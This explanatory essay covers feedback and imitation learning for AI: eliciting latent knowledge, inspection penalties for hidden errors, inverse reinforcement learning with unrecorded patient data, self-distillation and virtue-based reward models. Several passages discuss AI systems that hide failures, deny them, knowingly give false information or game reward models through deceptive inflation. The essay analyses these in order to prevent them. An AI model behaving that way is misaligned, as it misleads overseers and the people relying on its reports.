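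Delayed feedback works only if the consequences appear in time and people can trace them to the right act. Luck is less of a problem here than when colleagues judge a single decision by its outcome, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many training runs. When waiting would take too long, engineers can simulate the consequences. *RLHS* attributes some failures of RLHF to evaluators' poor predictions. In its experiments, which included advice to shoppers, letting evaluators see simulated outcomes before they gave feedback worked better than ordinary RLHF. But a simulation can omit the harm that matters, and an evaluator who relies on it would miss that harm too.

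Engineers could also ask the system what it knows, since it may have seen the error that the evaluator missed. Paul Christiano and colleagues described the difficulty with this in 2021, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". People can reward only what seems true to them, so a false answer that nobody can check gets as much reward as an honest one. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells her that they are growing. Even an honest system may represent the facts in a way that is hard to translate into terms people understand. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. They also cited OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which they read as showing that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information.

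Questions are more useful in combination with inspection. Suppose engineers ask after every CUDA run whether the system hid an error, and subtract a further L points if an inspection proves a denial false. A visible failure is worth −4. To an evaluator who remains 50 per cent suspicious, an uninspected silent log looks worth −2, while an inspected one that hid a failure gets −5 − L. Hiding a failure and denying it then scores worse on average than admitting it openly if the engineers inspect more than

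2 / (3 + L)

of the runs. Without an extra penalty this is again two-thirds, but with a penalty of 37 points it is only 5 per cent. The penalty works only if inspectors can recognise a false answer. It also falls on a system that gives a false answer because it failed to detect its own error, and so may teach it to confess to errors it never made.

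## What does a system learn by watching agents who know more than it does?

Engineers can have a system watch what people do instead of asking people to rate what the system does. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways of learning from conduct. In behavioural cloning, the system copies what people do in each situation. ALVINN, an early program from Carnegie Mellon University, used this method to learn to steer a vehicle from camera images, and drove across North America. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system infers the goals behind people's conduct and then works out how to pursue them. Engineers used IRL to teach a four-legged robot where to put its feet. Because the robot had learned what made a foothold good, it could also plan its steps on new terrain.

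### From choices to goals

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the conduct that yields the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from records of the situations people faced and what they chose. The program starts with an initial reward function, calculates what someone pursuing those rewards would do, and compares this with what the people did. It then adjusts the rewards and repeats the comparison until the two match as closely as possible.

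A system can infer people's goals from their choices only if they choose nearly as well as they can, since choices unrelated to their goals would not reveal them. Even perfect choices may fit more than one set of goals. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome would fit any conduct, because someone who values all outcomes equally can't choose wrongly.

A common version of IRL therefore assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better action. It uses the RLHF formula for evaluators comparing two attempts, with β at 1, and applies it to the values of two actions, A and B, where each value includes the action's consequences. A reward of zero now predicts that people will choose A and B equally often, so it no longer fits all behavior. If people choose B three times in four, B must be worth about 1.1 more than A.

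### The missing blood pressure

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital where treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure. The doctors measure each patient's blood pressure and always choose the right treatment, but the hospital's database doesn't include the readings.

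All the patients look alike to a system that learns from this database, yet 25 in every 100 get A and 75 get B. Ordinary IRL has to give each treatment a single value, so it infers that B is better for everybody and that the doctors, who in fact made no mistakes, chose wrongly for one patient in four.

A system that acted on this conclusion would give everyone B, which is right for 75 per cent of patients. If it instead copied the doctors' frequencies and gave A to a random quarter of patients, it would be right for only 62.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

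For a system without the readings, the safest policy may be to give everyone A, the treatment that the doctors use least. Suppose that giving B to a patient with low blood pressure does 10 units of harm, while giving A to any other patient does 1. For every 100 patients, always giving B does 250 units of harm, copying the doctors' frequencies does about 206, and always giving A does 75.

The case of Jill's three drugs is more extreme. Doctors who have tested the drugs always give whichever of B and C is the cure, never A. A system that watched them without seeing the test results would learn to gamble between B and C, although A is the only sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which of the two is the cure. The conduct of well-informed people doesn't show what a less informed person ought to do.

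Recording how the patients fared doesn't help enough. Suppose that in Benac and colleagues' hospital each treatment cures only the patients it suits. Every patient in the database recovers, so a system might conclude that both treatments always work, even though A would cure only a quarter of patients if everyone received it. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020) shows that such records can still set limits on how well each treatment could work. B cured the 75 per cent of patients who received it, so it must work for at least that many, and it might work for all of them, because nobody knows how the other 25 per cent would have done on it. By the same reasoning, A must work for between 25 and 100 per cent. The system then learns more from its own trials, using these limits to reject estimates that the records have ruled out. Zhang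 and Zavlanos tested this on robot motion planning, but trials on patients would be much harder to justify.

### How much information is missing?

The doctors' choices could also mean that they saw something the database leaves out. Benac and colleagues' method, minimum-perturbation IRL, finds the smallest amount of missing information that would make the recorded choices look nearly optimal.

The program first uses ordinary IRL to find the rewards that best explain all the doctors' choices from the recorded facts. It then keeps those rewards fixed and gives each patient's record its own corrections, which raise or lower the value of particular actions in particular situations. It searches for corrections that explain the choices the rewards left unexplained, and it penalizes corrections according to their size. Without the penalty, the corrections could simply reproduce every choice each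 doctor made.

In the blood-pressure example, ordinary IRL makes B worth 1.1 more than A. To make a doctor's choice of A look 95 per cent likely, the corrections must shift the comparison by about 4.0 in A's favour, making A worth 2.9 more than B. Making a choice of B look equally likely takes a shift of only about 1.8 in B's favour. The average shift across all patients, about 2.4, measures how much is missing. If the database had included blood pressure, no patient would have needed a correction.

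Benac and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of data. In simulated navigation tasks, an agent had to turn left or right at one or two forks, depending on facts the system couldn't see. In a cancer simulator, the agent decided each month, for up to 30 months, whether to give chemotherapy. The third set came from 1,684 real intensive-care stays, in which doctors treated low blood pressure with drugs, fluids, both or neither.

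| Data | What was hidden or visible | Choices matched by ordinary IRL | Choices matched with corrections | Average size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one fork | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two forks | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two forks | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All measurements but one visible | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
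| Cancer | Two measurements and the month visible | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Only the month visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements visible | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors visible | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only the time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only choices at the forks, since ordinary IRL already matched almost every choice elsewhere. The better matches are weak evidence for the method, because the program fits the corrections to the same choices they are meant to explain. The sizes of the corrections are more informative. In the navigation tasks, adding a second fork made no real difference to the size when the same hidden fact decided both turns, but adding a second hidden fact more than doubled it. In intensive care, adding measurements only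 weakly related to the doctors' choices left the size almost unchanged, while adding all the recorded measurements cut it by more than half.

In the navigation and cancer tests, the researchers hid the facts themselves, so they knew the choices were good and that something was missing. Nobody knows this about the intensive-care doctors. Suppose every patient in the blood-pressure example had needed B, and the doctors gave A to a quarter of them out of habit. The database would be the same, and the method would again calculate that 2.4 was missing.

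Benac and colleagues explicitly assume that the doctors are experts. A hospital could reasonably use a large result as a reason to collect better data before training anything on it. But it couldn't use the result to defend its doctors, since the calculation assumes their competence. To test that competence, someone would have to measure blood pressure in more patients, then check whether it predicts the doctors' choices and whether those choices help.

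### When copying can still succeed

A system may be able to work out a fact it can't see. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with five levers, one of which is correct throughout each round. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it sees a plus or minus sign, which is sometimes wrong. If it tries all the levers often enough, it should be able to find the correct one.

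A learner trained only on recordings of an expert may never work out which action is correct. In the recordings, the expert made all the earlier choices, so the learner treats its own earlier choices as the expert's. Suppose one of five levers is correct and the expert pulls it 95 per cent of the time. After each pull, a plus or minus sign indicates whether the lever was correct, and the sign is right 60 per cent of the time. The learner starts by pulling the third lever at random. If the expert had pulled it, that lever would be 76 times as likely to be correct as any one of the others, and a minus sign reduces this only to about 51 times. The learner therefore pulls the third lever again, treats that pull as more evidence, and becomes more confident. In some of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, such learners were still repeating their first choice after 2,000 pulls, and were right in only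 one round in five. Engineers have seen similar behaviour in driving systems, which may keep braking because they have just braked.

Interaction prevents this error. During training, the learner can act for itself and ask the expert what she would do next, or it can compare the results of its own actions with hers. It then learns that its earlier choices are not evidence of what the expert knows, and it relies only on the signs. After one minus sign, the third lever is two-thirds as likely to be correct as each of the others, so the learner has a reason to try another. In the lever game, interactive learners eventually did as well as the expert in every version where the signs were at all informative.

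The hidden fact must affect something the learner can see, and the learner must be able to recover from its early mistakes. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee also concerns average performance over a very long time, so a few bad choices at the start hardly affect it. On a hospital ward, though, a system that gave the standard drug and watched the monitor might soon discover that the patient's blood pressure had been low, but by then the patient could be dying.

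Often no expert is available to answer questions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses learning from recordings alone. In its example, an airline's experts set profit margins using what they know about seasons and events, but ticket prices also depend on changing costs that the experts don't know about. A system that copied the prices would mistake the effects of those costs for expert judgment.

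Shao and colleagues assume that such disturbances stop mattering after a known number of steps. Records older than that can still help predict the current situation but are unconnected to the current disturbance, so the program can use them to separate the experts' decisions from the noise. The history also contains clues to what the experts knew, such as the season. Perfect imitation is still impossible in this setting, and the method is designed only to make the difference as small as possible. The longer a disturbance lasts, the older the records must be and the less they help.

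### Language models that copy a better-informed teacher

Engineers face the same difficulty when they train a language model by on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. The student gets a problem and tries to solve it. The teacher also gets extra material, such as a worked solution, and at each word of the student's attempt, training moves the student's prediction for the next word towards the teacher's.

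In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove that the student matches the teacher best by averaging what the teacher would do across everything the teacher might have seen. In the blood-pressure example, the student would give A to a random quarter of patients. More training cannot remove the remaining mismatch, which equals the information the teacher's choices carry about the hidden material. For the doctors, this is about 0.81 bits per patient.

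*PAST* (2026) describes a teacher whose advice is always correct but doesn't help the student learn. The student has to write a row of identical digits, all zeros or all ones. It chooses each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. The teacher secretly knows the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every step. Anyone who followed this advice throughout would succeed. But the student can't predict the last digit from the ones before it, so on average the advice looks like a coin toss.

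Hossain and colleagues tested where the teacher's extra knowledge mattered by cutting off students' attempts at maths problems at various points and having the teacher and the student each finish them. With the smallest model, when the original attempt had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time and the student 37 per cent. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. The researchers therefore trained students mostly on their successful attempts, where the teacher needed little information that the student lacked. This improved scores by 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points at all three model sizes, while the usual method improved the smallest model by about 3 points but the largest by only 0.14.

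Other results also suggest caution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports that information available only to the teacher has lowered some reasoning models' scores by up to 17 per cent in relative terms. In *DOPD* (2026), such information helped slightly early in training but hurt performance later.

A student can also pick up a teacher's confidence without the evidence for it. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on science questions. Its accuracy rose from 31 to 49 per cent and its average stated confidence from 90 to 97 per cent. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed from 59 to 48 points, although Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of training makes overconfidence worse. To correct the overconfidence, they teach the model to report how often it succeeds without the teacher's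 extra material. This made the model somewhat underconfident, with 50 per cent accuracy and 38 per cent confidence.

### Conduct is not the same as values

People who know more than a system may still be poor teachers, because they also act from weakness, habit and self-interest. One of the doctor's colleagues leaves half of his readings off the chart. A system that assumed he chose nearly optimally would infer that he doesn't value complete records much, but he may value them and be careless.

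The experiments on avoiding information show how much such an inference can depend on the situation. A system that watched the participants who could see both payments would conclude that most people will give up a dollar to help a stranger. If it instead watched those who could avoid finding out what the stranger would get, it would conclude that most people won't, even though the two groups presumably had much the same values.

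Benac and colleagues note that researchers have developed versions of IRL for people who have false beliefs, plan badly or change their goals. These versions can prevent some serious mistakes. For example, Kiesewetter's doctor had misleading evidence that treatment A would cure her patient. A system that knew A was lethal and assumed she knew this too would infer that she wanted to kill him.

Engineers have to decide in advance what kinds of mistakes the system should allow for in the people it watches. Consider a student who watches television every evening instead of revising. He may prefer television, or he may care more about his exam but be weak-willed. Programs built on these two explanations could predict his evenings equally well but lead to different conclusions about what he values. The engineers could ask him, but people often flatter themselves about their motives.

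Conduct has some advantages over opinions as evidence. An evaluator can approve of generosity without giving up the dollar it costs the participant. An experienced doctor may also respond to signs that she has never put into words. The assumption that people choose near-optimally is most plausible for practised skills with quick, visible results. It is least plausible when people are tempted to do something they would not defend, and a system could then easily learn the temptation as a value.

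### Training towards a virtuous character

Engineers could try to avoid this by choosing a better example for the system to follow. A 2026 proposal would train a language model to acquire the character of an ideally virtuous agent, the kind of person the virtuous-agent account of right action invokes. Because no such person is available to watch, a reward model would score how well each response expresses that character, and training would use the scores to improve the language model.

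The proposal treats these scores as a rough guide to virtue, much as a child can learn from praise without thinking that being good means being praised. The reward model would also judge the reasoning behind a response and lower the score if the language model seemed to be seeking approval or power. Supporters argue that language models already have some understanding of virtue, which training can deepen. They add that a model that behaves well only for reward has failed to acquire the intended character.

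This is a reasonable description of the goal, but it doesn't give the reward model any more information. If a sincere model and a strategic one produce the same responses and the same written reasoning, they get the same score, so training could still produce deceptive inflation. Supporters accept that reward models can be wrong and exploitable, but regard this as an implementation problem. It is a serious one, because the language model learns which responses are virtuous only from the scores.

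Supporters also argue that pretending is harder than being virtuous. A pretender has to work out both what a virtuous agent would do and when it can safely do something else, which gets harder as situations vary more. But a system could learn what the reward model approves of without keeping two sets of standards. More varied tests would expose the difference between approved and virtuous conduct only where the reward model can detect it. Even a virtuous system could choose the wrong drug if nobody had told it the patient's blood pressure.

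Engineers can use both agents' conduct and observers' judgments of it as evidence. If doctors regularly do something that evaluators condemn, the evaluators may have missed a reason for it, or the doctors may have a bad habit. Someone should find out which before a system learns from either group.

| | Learning from observers' judgments | Learning from agents' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks information | The people who evaluate the system see only part of what it did | The system sees only part of what the people knew when they acted |
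| Typical error | The system learns to do what looks good to the evaluators | The system mistakes well-informed choices for errors, or weakness and habit for values |
| What engineers must assume | What the evaluators believe when they see a particular record | How competent the people are, what they believed and what kinds of mistakes they make |
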